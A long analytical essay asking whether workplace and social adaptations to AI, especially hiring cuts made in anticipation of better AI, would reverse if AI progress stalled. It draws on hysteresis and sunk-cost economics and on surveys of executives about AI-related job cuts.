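# Would Society's Adaptation to AI Reverse if AI Stopped Improving?

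## The question and the distinctions it needs

Employers, workers, schools and governments are changing what they do because of artificial intelligence (AI). Some of the changes respond to what AI systems can already do. Others respond to forecasts, as when a company hires fewer people or a student avoids a profession because of what they think AI will be able to do in a few years. If AI stopped improving, many of those forecasts would prove wrong, but it is far from clear that the changes based on them would reverse. As of December 2026, AI is still improving fast, so the stop is hypothetical.

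Suppose an accounting firm closes its trainee programme because the partners expect AI to do the trainees' work within three years. If the AI has not arrived by then, the firm can reopen the programme, and it will probably find recruits quickly. KPMG puts the time to fill an entry-level job that requires AI skills in Britain at 30 days, against 51 days for a manager's job. But the recruits will be beginners, nobody at the firm will have one or two years' experience, and some years later it will be short of junior managers. AB magazine, published by the accountancy body ACCA, has made the same point about companies in general, saying that cuts to graduate schemes shrink the supply of people they will need in five or ten years. The firm could poach from its rivals, unless they closed their programmes too. Meanwhile, the graduates who would have joined have gone into other work. The firm can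 restore its trainee budget within a year but not the missing cohort, so it has to pay to fill the gap or wait until later recruits have gained enough experience.

PwC, one of the four largest accounting firms, is a partial real-world example. It confirmed in August 2025 that it was reducing campus recruitment, and *A Big 4 Firm Is Cutting Back on Entry-Level Hiring* (Shibu, 2025) reported a target of one-third fewer entry-level hires within three years. According to Management Consulted's *PwC Entry-Level Recruiting To Slow*, the firm's internal presentation gave AI as only one of three reasons, along with offshoring and unusually low staff turnover. A year later, The Next Web's *PwC is hiring fewer consultants and accountants* reported that PwC's US chief executive, Paul Griggs, said the firm had hired fewer of both than two years before and that he expected this to continue. The mixture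 of reasons makes such cases harder to learn from. If PwC's partners lost faith in AI tomorrow, offshoring would still hold junior hiring down, and an observer could easily mistake the lack of recovery for the lingering effect of a bad forecast.

### Capability, use and expectation

Discussions of AI and work tend to conflate capability, use and expectation. Capability is what the best AI systems can do. Use is how widely people and organisations employ those systems, and for how much of their work. Expectation is what people believe the systems will be able to do later. The three influence one another, but any of them can level off or fall while the others keep rising. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* already makes part of this distinction. It treats adoption and labour displacement as uncertainties separate from technical progress, so they can turn out differently even when the rate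 of progress is the same.

AI capability and market sentiment can diverge widely, as they did in the autumn of 2026. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides a good measure of capability. It uses 240 projects, most of them from freelance platforms, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a human professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the professional did, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the developer Anthropic, passed on 41.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 17.9% for the model's immediate predecessor and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The index leaves out physical work and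 projects that need contact with the client, so 41.3% is not a share of all jobs, but the rise over thirteen months is strong evidence of improvement on the kind of work the index covers.

Other measures show the same trend. Developers track pretraining loss, which is roughly how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before further training turns it into an assistant. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of it in November. From that record Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss (on a logarithmic scale) had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February, some seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, showed on 4 December that Anthropic's loss is falling too. Such disclosures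 are rare, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's figures as evidence, at last, from inside a closed laboratory. Most people who form a view about where AI is heading have never seen the developers' own curves, which is one reason why expectation and capability can diverge.

There is a dispute about how much of this carries over into ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google with the length extrapolated from benchmarks, both at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated figure was 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. Naam disputes the level of capability and how fast it is growing, but he also reports that the tasks AI completed at OpenAI got longer between June and October.

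Share prices fell while AI capabilities kept improving. The Nasdaq Composite, an American index heavy with technology companies, reached a record on 6 October and then slid. The broader S&P 500 index lost 4.4% on 5 November, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. On the same day, the evaluation group METR published its finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and stocks fell again. *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026) reported a 5.3% drop that wiped out the Nasdaq's gains for the year. After a further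 fall on 4 December, the Nasdaq stood at 24,187.

Investors in the sell-off marked down the profits they hoped for, but this should not be read as a collapse of belief in the technology. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (Reuters, 2026) reports worries about interest rates, the debts of smaller data-centre companies, the return on enormous spending, and an election result that could hold up construction. One fund manager quoted there described a market moving "from the promise of AI to the price of AI" but also called AI transformative in the long run. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes the analyst Dan Ives, who brought forward his date for the peak in the growth of technology companies' investment from 2028 or 2029 to 2027, but still expected that investment to pass $1 trillion that year. It is much less clear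 whether investors also lowered their expectations of what AI would be able to do, which is the kind of fall in expectations that matters for trainees and students.

A cleaner example comes from a year earlier. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps enough for AI to complete software tasks that take a person eight hours half of the time. After GPT-5's release that August, he concluded that progress had not been that fast. Yet the length of task that AI could manage was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. A well-informed observer lowered his expectations even though progress had sped up, because it had sped up less than he had thought it might.

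Use also changes independently of capability. OpenAI ended November 2026 with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). That was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% short of the company's target, after a muted response to a new model. Revenue is only a rough gauge of use. Developers also cut their prices (Anthropic charges a fifth less for Fable 5.2 than for the model before it), so use can grow while revenue stays flat. So far, only scenarios describe the opposite case, in which use grows and capability does not. In one called "Plateau", the European think tank CFG imagined that AI would hit technical limits around 2026 while smaller and cheaper models kept spreading to new users and languages. The date was wrong, but the mechanism is plausible, because people can take years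 to find uses for a tool that has stopped changing.

### Realised and anticipatory adaptation

The separation matters because society adapts both to what AI systems can already do (realised adaptation) and to what they may do later (anticipatory adaptation). Fortune (2025) reported that Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, said AI had let him reduce his customer-support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. If his account is right, that cut is a realised adaptation. The same article reported that Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, expected AI to shrink the company's corporate workforce "in the next few years". Any job that Amazon left unfilled because of this forecast would be an anticipatory adaptation.

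Now suppose a stall, meaning a period of years in which the best AI systems stop improving appreciably while existing systems stay available. The software that answers Salesforce's customers would still work as well as before, so there is no reason to expect those 4,000 jobs to return. Other companies that had not yet bought such software might still do so, and support jobs could go on disappearing for years after the last improvement in AI. Those losses would mean that society was still adapting to existing AI, though someone who watched only the employment figures might conclude that it was failing to adjust back.

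Only changes made in anticipation of better AI can test whether adaptation would reverse, because only they lose their justification in a stall. They do not lose it immediately, since a stall is hard to recognise while it is happening. Employers may go on expecting the next model to do trainees' work long after progress has stopped. The pressure to reverse begins when expectations fall, which could be years later. It could also begin without a stall, if people lose confidence in AI's progress while the technology is still improving. A firm that reopened its trainee programme then might have to close it again.

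Companies rarely base decisions only on what AI can do now or only on what they expect it to do later. PwC's partners can see AI doing part of a junior accountant's work today and can guess what it will do in 2028, but outsiders can't tell from an announcement how much each consideration mattered. Executives' explanations are unreliable because crediting AI for job cuts makes the company look good. Outsiders can usually do no more than estimate how many of the jobs existing systems could have taken over at the time.

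A withdrawal of AI differs from a stall because capability that people had come to rely on disappears. A government might ban a system, its price might rise beyond what users will pay, or it might fail so badly that they stop using it. Realised adaptations then lose their cause along with anticipatory ones. Anthropic's customers experienced a mild version of this in 2026, when they temporarily lost access to Claude Fable 5. Salesforce could keep its smaller support staff through a stall of any length, but after a withdrawal it would need people again. The two events can also be linked. If falling share prices cut funding for data centres, computing power could become scarce and expensive, which would raise prices for ordinary users. UBS analysts, in an estimate that Reuters cites, thought that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the data-centre capacity expected in the US in 2028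 at risk. That would slow growth without shutting down anything already running.

### The test of return

The question for any anticipatory change is whether it reverses when expectations return to their old level and, if so, how fast and at whose expense.

The answer depends on which outcome one measures. In the accounting firm, the number of trainee places might recover in a year or two and the number of mid-level accountants in perhaps ten, while the careers of the graduates who never got in may or may not recover. A slow return differs from hysteresis, in which removing the cause does not by itself undo the effect, and both differ from a change that nobody can afford to undo. The firm pays to rebuild its programme but does not compensate the graduates for the years in between, so a recovery that looks complete in its accounts can leave out their losses. "Return" has to mean return to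 where things would have been without the forecast. If offshoring was going to shrink the intake by a tenth anyway, a recovery to nine-tenths of the original intake is a full one.

The level at which AI stalled would also matter. Suppose a design agency stops hiring juniors, a decision that pays only if AI can complete 60% of projects like those in the Remote Labor Index. This was a long bet in October 2025, when the best agent completed 2.5%. At 41.3% it is still a bet, and a stall now would leave the agency short of people. A stall at 70% would not, because the anticipatory change would already have become a realised one without any further decision by the agency. A later stall would not necessarily do less harm, since expectations tend to rise with capability. The harm depends on how far AI falls short of what people had counted on when it stops improving, and on how much they had already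 given up in reliance on it.

Nobody has observed any of this directly, because AI progress has not stalled. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) includes "Progress Stalls" as one of four scenarios; in the others, progress slows, continues or accelerates. The record so far fits the faster end of that range. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined. The evidence on reversal therefore comes from other shocks, such as recessions that ended, and from employers who cut staff for AI and then changed their minds while AI was still improving. Those employers are the closer parallel, but they had a reason to hesitate over rehiring because the next model might do the job after all, and a stall would remove that reason.

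## Slow recovery, hysteresis and irreversibility

Suppose a company cut a team because of a forecast about AI, the forecast failed, and two years later the team is still missing. The company may be rebuilding it slowly. It may have settled into working without the team, even though it would not make the same cut today. Or it may want the team back but be unable to get it at a price it can afford. Outsiders who watched only the headcount could not tell which had happened, but the difference matters because waiting is enough only if the company is already rebuilding. A company that has settled needs some intervention to make it rebuild, and if no affordable intervention would work, only action before the cut could have helped.

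### Persistence and unit roots

Let x(t) be the staffing gap in year t, meaning the difference between the number of staff a company has and the number it would have had without the forecast. The simplest model of a slow return is

x(t) = ρx(t−1),

where ρ (the Greek letter rho) is a number between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0.9, a tenth of the remaining gap closes every year. Half of the original gap has closed after about 6.6 years, which is the logarithm of 0.5 divided by the logarithm of 0.9, and nine-tenths after about 22 years. At ρ = 0.5 the company is halfway back after one year, and at ρ = 0.99 after 69. This is persistence. A persistent gap can outlast a career, but it closes without anyone's help once its cause has gone.

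At ρ = 1 the gap never closes by itself. Economists say such a series has a unit root, meaning that each year starts from wherever the last one ended and nothing draws the series back to an earlier level. Values of 0.95 and 1 lead to very different outcomes in the long run, but they are hard to tell apart in ten years of data. At ρ = 0.95 about 60% of the gap is still open after a decade, and other shocks can easily hide the 40% that has closed.

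Some economists define hysteresis as a unit root. *Hysteresis and Business Cycles*, by Cerra, Fatás and Saxena, quotes one such definition from 1989, and Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Summers used the idea to explain European unemployment. In a unit-root model, the full effect of even the smallest shock is permanent unless an equal shock in the opposite direction cancels it. This describes employers poorly, because a company waits until the case for change is strong enough to justify the disruption. It does not dismiss a fraction of a team each time its forecast for AI rises slightly, or rehire the same fraction when the forecast falls.

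Cross (2014), in *Unemployment*, recounts how J. A. Ewing coined "hysteresis" in 1881, from the Greek for being behind, after experiments in which he twisted magnetised wires back and forth. When he reversed the twist, the magnetism did not retrace its path. Göcke (2002), in *Various Concepts of Hysteresis Applied in Economics*, uses the term "genuine" hysteresis for the economic counterpart, in which a temporary shock moves a firm from one branch of behaviour to another. Amable, Henry and colleagues point out in *Complex Remanence vs. Simple Persistence* that the combined behaviour of such firms may be hard to distinguish from a unit root in the data. So we can learn little about what would bring employment back from a statistical finding that it has not returned.

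### Sunk costs and the band of inaction

Hysteresis in the stricter sense needs a threshold, and a common source of thresholds is sunk costs, which can't be recovered once paid. In 1989 the economist Avinash Dixit worked out how sunk costs create thresholds for firms entering and leaving a market. A firm pays once to enter and may have to pay again to leave, while the price of its product fluctuates. It enters only when the price is high enough to repay the entry cost as well as the running costs. Once inside, it stays at prices at which it would not have entered, because leaving would not recover the entry cost.

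*Economic Hysteresis with Multiple Inputs* (Göcke, 2018) gives a version simple enough to check by hand. A firm needs capital K, which it can resell when it leaves the market. It also pays a sunk cost H to enter and a sunk cost F to leave. If i is the interest rate and the firm expects today's price to last forever, it enters when the price exceeds i(K + H) and leaves when the price falls below i(K − F). Economists call the range between these two prices the band of inaction, where a firm stays in the market if it is already there and stays out if it is not.

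The same reasoning applies to staff. Suppose that replacing a team with AI costs a firm a one-off £60,000 in severance pay and reorganisation, and that rebuilding the team would cost £80,000 in recruitment and training. At a discount rate of 10%, a saving of £1 a year for ever is worth £10 today. The firm replaces the team if it expects to save more than £6,000 a year, and rebuilds it only if AI leaves the firm more than £8,000 a year worse off than the team would. Between those thresholds, it keeps whichever it already has.

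Now the firm forecasts that AI will save it 20 a year. That saving has a present value of 200, far more than the 60 it costs to replace the team, so the firm goes ahead. But once it has counted errors and lost customers, AI turns out to cost 5 a year more than the team did. Carrying on with AI has a present cost of 50, while going back would cost 80, so the firm carries on. A competitor that never believed the forecast still has its team and has no reason to pay 60 to lose 5 a year. The two firms now have the same technology, prices and beliefs, and neither is making a mistake, but only the competitor has a team.

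A temporary subsidy can undo this. If the government offered the first firm a one-off grant of 31 towards rebuilding, the firm's own cost would fall to 49, just below the 50 it would save, and it would rehire. It would then keep the team after the grant ended, for the same reason as its competitor, so a permanent subsidy would be unnecessary. This is a small example of beneficial hysteresis. Cross stresses that hysteresis works in both directions, so booms can leave lasting benefits just as recessions leave lasting damage.

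Uncertainty widens the band. Suppose AI's annual advantage over the team will either rise or fall by 6 next year, with equal probability, and then stay constant. A firm that still has its team and expects to save an average of 8 a year would gain 20 by cutting the team now (80 in savings minus the 60 it costs to cut). If the firm waits a year, it will cut only if the saving has risen to 14, for a gain of 80 (140 − 60). The chance of that is one half, so waiting is worth about 36 after discounting by a year. Waiting is better because the firm avoids spending 60 on a saving that may turn out to be only 2 a year.

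In Göcke's formula for a one-off change of this sort, each threshold moves outwards by ε/(1 + 2i), where ε is the size of the possible change. Here the shift is 6/1.2, or 5. The firm now cuts only if it expects to save more than 11 a year, and rebuilds only if AI does worse than people by more than 13. The band between the thresholds has grown from 14 to 24, although the average forecast is the same. Belke and Göcke (1999), in *A Simple Model of Hysteresis in Employment under Exchange Rate Uncertainty*, found the same widening in a model with hiring and firing costs.

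A stall that everyone recognised would remove much of this uncertainty. A firm that had cut its team and was losing 10 a year might have been waiting to see whether the next model was better. Once it knew that no better model would come for years, it would rebuild the team, since 10 is more than 8. A firm that still had its team and expected to save 8 a year by cutting it had also been waiting, and it would now go ahead. The stall could therefore cause rehiring and dismissals at the same time, and total employment might change little.

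Uncertainty usually favours leaving things as they are, but there are exceptions. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, modelled a research project with unpredictable results and found that a firm may abandon it quickly as its profitability declines, sometimes even while it still expects a profit. A company running a small trial to learn what AI can do is more like Weeds's firm than like one that has already dismissed a department, so companies may well drop trials much faster than they reverse completed cuts.

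Firms also differ in their costs, so the number of teams lost across the economy depends on how high expectations peaked as well as where they end up. Take ten firms that all expect the same saving from AI. One cuts a team if the expected saving exceeds 2 a year and rebuilds it if the expected loss exceeds 2, another has thresholds of 4, and so on up to 20. If the expected saving rises to 13, six firms cut. If it then falls to −5, the two with the lowest thresholds rebuild and four teams are still missing. Had the expected saving peaked at 7 before falling to −5, three firms would have cut, the same two would have rebuilt, and one team would be missing.

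In the hysteresis models Cross describes, a large shock keeps its influence until a larger one overrides it. Only the peaks and troughs matter in these models, not the time between them. Cross says this assumption may fail, and for staff it almost certainly does, because a firm can recall a team far more easily after a month than after five years.

### Several stable states

Sunk costs can hold back a single firm whatever its competitors do. Hysteresis can also arise when each firm's best choice depends on what the others choose. For example, training juniors might be profitable in an industry only if enough firms do it, because colleges then keep the necessary courses open and rivals have less need to poach. This pattern often comes from increasing returns, where each participant makes joining more attractive for the next.

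A diagram of it needs only a horizontal line from 0 to 100, for the percentage of firms that train, with marks at 10, 40 and 80. The levels 10 and 80 are stable states, so the arrows on both sides of each point towards it, because an industry near either level moves back to it. The level 40 is the threshold between them, so the arrows on both sides point away from it. These arrows result, for example, if the percentage x changes at a rate proportional to −(x − 10)(x − 40)(x − 80).

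If a scare about AI cuts the share of firms that train from 80% to 50%, the share recovers on its own. If the scare cuts it to 30%, the share keeps falling to 10% and stays there after the scare is over. This can happen even if no firm has paid a sunk cost and every firm would gladly train again if it believed that enough others would. A subsidy that lifts the share from 10% to 35% and then ends has no lasting effect, but one that lifts it to 45% can end safely because the share will then rise to 80% without it. Helping firms one at a time, as the rebuilding grant did, may fail here unless the help reaches enough of them together.

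An industry just above the threshold recovers slowly. By the equation above, an industry at 42% recovers only about an eighth as fast as one at 60%, so for some years observers could easily mistake it for one that was not recovering.

Whole economies may have states of this kind. Cerra and colleagues describe models in which an economy switches between low and high growth, and a recession permanently lowers the level of output. But they also describe an older school, real business cycle theory, which explained lasting changes in output by permanent changes in technology, without hysteresis. A stall in AI progress would leave the same ambiguity, because the jobs that existing AI has taken over would not return even without hysteresis.

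### Irreversible for whom?

A change becomes irreversible when going back costs more than anyone would pay. In the staffing example, suppose rebuilding the team costs 800 instead of 80. AI would then have to do worse than people by more than 80 a year before the firm went back. If the team's work was never worth more than 50 a year to the firm after wages, the firm would give up the work rather than rebuild the team, however badly AI failed, even though rebuilding would still be physically possible. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, places irreversibility at the end of a scale that runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion. A change's place on the scale depends on how long its effects last, what it costs to revoke them, and how well something else can substitute for what people have lost.

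Some people can bear these costs and others cannot, so Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, define irreversibility relative to a party. Leaving aside harmful things that a change creates, such as nuclear waste, they consider a change irreversible for a party if its effects can be expected to last for that party's lifetime, the party cannot acquire the means to undo them, and it has lost something that it has reason to consider irreplaceable. A new law can thus be irreversible for an individual but not for the government that passed it.

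A translator might retire at 60 because her agency expects AI to take over. If the agency was wrong, it can hire someone else, so the cut in its headcount is reversible. The translator may have lost her clients and five years of work that she enjoyed, and a pension top-up would compensate her without giving her those years back. Pols and Romijn illustrate the difference with a borrowed example, in which bread may compensate someone for the loss of a glass of water but is no substitute for it. Employment among people in their early sixties could meanwhile recover completely without any early retirees returning, as younger workers reach that age and stay on.

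Restoring a repealed law may not undo the effects of repealing it. Suppose a parliament drops the requirement that a doctor check every scan, because it expects AI to do better, and restores the requirement four years later, but some of the radiologists who left do not return. Pols and Romijn would have policymakers treat a law without an expiry date as permanent for people who cannot repeal it themselves, even though a later government might repeal it. Their definition of irreversibility depends on what people can expect when the change is made, so a change can count as irreversible for someone and still be undone later. This definition suits a parliament deciding whether to act, but is less suited to a researcher who wants to know, ten years later, whether the effects went away.

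If a university closes a course in technical drawing and reopens it ten years later, the institution has recovered, provided that its graduates are as good as before. If the course reopened because applications rose again, the recovery was merely slow. If it would have stayed closed without a government grant, this was hysteresis, because the closure had outlasted its cause and it took an outside push to reverse it. Neither description covers the people who were 18 when the course closed and went into other work, or the resulting missing cohort in the profession.

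It is hardest to tell whether the adaptation has reversed when a company dismisses a team because of a forecast about AI and later rehires the same people at lower pay. If pay in the occupation would have fallen anyway, perhaps because existing AI makes the work easier, the forecast has had no lasting effect on wages. If pay fell because the workers lost their seniority and had to accept whatever they were offered, the forecast has had a lasting effect. Counting jobs would show a full reversal and miss the workers' loss of earnings, which might last for the rest of their careers.

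One objection to the term "irreversible" is that everything is irreversible in some respect, so the word excludes nothing. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, accepts the premise because time runs in one direction. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, those working hours are gone for good. Spiekermann (2022), in *Irreversible loss*, also discusses the objection. Pols and Romijn add that it is just as unhelpful to call nothing irreversible on the grounds that unlimited time, energy and money could in principle undo the effects of any change.

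The best reply is that what matters is the cost of restoring the function people valued, not whether the past can be recreated exactly. Verbruggen similarly defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore a system's "functional performance". By that test, the accounting firm that closed its trainee programme has reversed its decision when it again has enough competent managers, even if they are not the people it would have hired in the missing years. The firm can compare the cost of filling the gap with what the managers are worth to it.

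The reply works less well for things that people value for their own sake. Pols and Romijn object to definitions based only on function because a rebuilt Eiffel Tower might still not be the thing people cared about. Sunstein likewise distinguishes between losing something that differs in kind from any replacement and losing flexibility when more information is on its way, which is the concern behind quasi-option value. Occupations can also be irreplaceable in the first sense. A musician who retrains as a nurse at the same salary has recovered her income, but she may reasonably deny that she has recovered what she lost. In a later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), Sunstein allows that outsiders may never know whether a remedy is enough. They can usually find out for an employer or a college by checking whether the work is getting done or the graduates are competent. It is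 well worth following a person's earnings and employment over many years, but those figures will miss part of the loss.

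## Staff cuts made on forecasts of AI, and how many were reversed

The staffing examples so far have assumed that employers cut jobs because of what they expect AI to become, and many executives say they do. In December 2025 Thomas Davenport, who studies how organisations adopt technology, and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries. According to *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026), the Return on AI Institute's press release for their report, nearly 90% of organisations had "reduced or frozen hiring" in anticipation of AI's productivity gains. Only 2% had made large staff cuts tied to AI they had already introduced.

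Press accounts report these answers differently. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claimed 1,100% increase in AI-driven layoffs in 2025 might be misleading*, more than 600 of the executives had laid people off in anticipation of AI, and another 29% had slowed their hiring. HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* gives 90% for slower hiring and 60% for staff cuts, which would mean at least half of the organisations did both. The numbers fit together best if each executive picked a single answer. About 60% would then have chosen staff cuts and 29% slower hiring, and the press release would have described their total as a slowdown in hiring.

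The "thirty times" in the release's title is 60% divided by 2%, but the two figures measure different things. HCAMag quotes the report as counting "actual or planned" reductions in anticipation of AI, so some of the 60% may only have planned cuts. The 2% covers only large cuts that had already happened. A company that had dismissed four people because its software already did their work would appear in neither figure. The Return on AI Institute, an advisory firm that Davenport and Srinivasan founded, also has a commercial interest. Its partner Scaled Agile sells a system for training workforces in AI, and the report recommends training. The executives may still have answered truthfully, but it is safer to treat 60% as an upper limit on the share of these companies that had cut jobs because of a forecast.

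In *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, by the consultancy McKinsey, 32% of executives surveyed in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount over the following year. A year later, 14% reported that it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change. Yet McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 39% expected a reduction in the year ahead. The higher forecast may have been reasonable, since the AI on sale in the summer of 2026 was much better than the AI of a year before. But it suggests that one failed forecast does not lower expectations while the technology keeps improving.

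*AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports on a survey by the research firm Gartner of 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. Of those who had piloted AI or other autonomous technology, 80% had reduced their workforce. Companies that earned good returns on the technology had cut staff at nearly the same rate as companies that earned poor returns. Helen Poitevin, a Gartner analyst who worked on the study, described the cuts as "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts".

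*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey, found almost no effect on jobs. It covered nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and more than 90% reported that AI had not affected their firm's employment over the past three years. According to the workplace publication Charter, 5% said AI had reduced headcount and 4% said it had increased it. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. About two-thirds of that reduction would come from hiring fewer people, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary by America's National Bureau of Economic Research.

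### Why the surveys disagree

Bloom's team ran its survey in the same winter as Davenport and Srinivasan, so progress in AI cannot explain why 60% of executives reported cuts in one survey and 5% in the other. Some of the apparent conflict between surveys arises because some count firms and others count jobs. If 60 out of 100 firms, each with 1,000 staff, dismiss five people each, 60% of firms have made cuts but only 0.3% of jobs have gone. This helps to reconcile Gartner's 80% with tiny changes in total employment, but it does not explain the gap between 60% and 5%, because both are shares of firms.

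Perhaps the difference is that only big companies cut staff. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 American finance executives and separated firms with at least 500 employees from smaller ones. On average, the large firms estimated AI's effect on their employment at −0.01% in 2025 and expected −0.7% in 2026. Respondents chose from ranges, and the researchers counted "little to no change" as zero and a fall of 1% to 5% as a fall of 3%. If 60% of the large firms had chosen the 1% to 5% range and the rest had reported no change, the average would have been −1.8%. So either most cuts were too small to register, or growth at other firms offset them, or the two surveys reached very different companies.

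The wording of the questions may matter more than the size of the firms. Baslandze and colleagues asked about changes attributable to using AI. A company that has left ten posts empty because it expects AI to do the work in 2028 could truthfully answer that using AI has had no effect on its employment. The NBER summary also describes the finding of Yotzov and colleagues as an effect of AI use. Such questions measure realised adaptation and can miss anticipatory adaptation altogether, whereas Davenport and Srinivasan asked about anticipation directly. Executives' forecasts are a hint of what the other surveys may have missed, because a large firm that expects to need fewer clerks next year has a good reason to stop hiring them now.

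Gartner's 80% has a different weakness, which is that large companies were shrinking anyway. Among companies in the S&P Global 1200 share index, 83% had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier, and only 13% had more (S&P Global, 2026). The two groups of companies differ, but if about five in six large companies lost staff for any reason, it is unsurprising that four in five companies that had piloted AI did too. Gartner's figure would be evidence about AI only if companies without an AI pilot had cut staff less often.

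Answers also depend on the period and the share of the company that the question covers. In the summer of 2025, 35% of chief executives told KPMG that they planned AI-related reductions "in some areas" over the next two to five years. Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) reports that a later KPMG survey found the opposite view more common among American companies. A bank that wants fewer clerks and more engineers could truthfully give both answers. The surveys also disagree on the trend. Brightmine's *Fewer CEOs believe AI will reduce hiring* reports that 20% of 1,200 chief executives told the consultancy EY-Parthenon that AI would reduce hiring, down from 46% in 2024, whereas McKinsey's measure has risen. If employers' expectations had already fallen far, McKinsey's results should have shown some sign of it.

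A survey of executives is reliable only if its respondents really are executives. Yotzov and colleagues used American and British panels run by central banks, which recruit people by telephone, confirm their position and company, and do not pay them. The researchers warn that paid online surveys of executives can attract impostors, who made up as much as 80% of respondents by one estimate. The Return on AI Institute's release does not describe how it found its 1,006 executives, so its survey may or may not have this problem. The central-bank surveys deserve more weight on how many jobs AI has already eliminated, but they are less informative about hiring that employers have held back because of a forecast.

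None of these surveys can show what a company would have done if it had expected less of AI, which would take an experiment. *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) reports one conducted with German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025. The advisers first estimated what share of the core tasks in four occupations computers could take over. Three-quarters of them, chosen at random, then saw their estimates beside those of experts, which were 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors. Advisers who saw these figures raised their own estimates, especially for the clerks and assistants, expected higher revenue and profits, and planned more training. But they did not change their plans to hire or dismiss people, and data from Germany's largest vacancy aggregator showed no change in the jobs they advertised.

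This is good causal evidence that employers can come to believe software could do far more of their staff's work and still not cut jobs. The trade has special reasons to keep staff, though. Clerks had been scarce for years, and a fee schedule largely fixes what advisers may charge, so a practice that saves time earns more by taking on extra clients. The expert estimates also described what existing technology could do, which is not quite a forecast. A listed company under pressure from shareholders might react differently. Even so, if raising expectations didn't change hiring at these practices, lowering them probably wouldn't either.

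Employers probably do adapt to AI in advance, but they seem to do it more by leaving vacancies unfilled than by dismissing people. The size of the effect is uncertain because the 60% figure is too loose to measure it and the more careful surveys mostly asked about something else.

### AI as a pretext

Some employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, which critics call "AI washing". Investors are likely to prefer a company that cuts jobs because its technology is advancing to one that cuts them because its sales are falling. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that some companies were blaming AI in this way, that AI was displacing workers elsewhere, and that he did not know the proportions. According to Charter, Bloom thinks AI is a less likely cause of the recent layoffs than interest rates, tariffs and the pressure on technology companies to meet earnings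 targets while they invest heavily in AI.

The best-known count of layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps dismissed workers find jobs. It recorded about 1.2 million job cuts in 2025, and employers gave AI as the reason for around 55,000 of them, or less than 5%. In March and April 2026 AI was the leading reason, and employers had already attributed 49,135 cuts to it that year. Because Challenger records the reasons employers give, its figures would rise if AI were replacing more people or if blaming AI became fashionable, and they can't show which is happening.

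*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), a survey of managers, found that 41.9% of firms whose revenue had been declining for some time expected AI to reduce their hiring of entry-level staff, against 28.5% of other firms. Managers at the declining firms were also more pessimistic about hiring experienced staff. If AI alone were driving these expectations, a firm's recent sales should make little difference, so some managers may be blaming AI for hiring less when they would have done so anyway. But firms that are short of money also have more reason to use AI to save on wages, and managers have little to gain from giving a researcher an excuse meant for shareholders.

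Tom's Hardware's survey of the evidence includes two other arguments for the pretext theory. The research firm Forrester found that companies announcing AI-related layoffs rarely had a mature AI system ready to do the work. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, argued that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, productivity would be rising faster than it is. Both are good arguments against the idea that AI had already taken over the jobs, but they are much weaker against anticipatory adaptation. A company that sincerely but prematurely cuts staff because it expects AI to replace them soon also has no mature system, and we would not expect its productivity to jump before that system arrives. Distinguishing a pretext from a sincere but premature cut would require comparing companies with similar finances and different expectations of AI.

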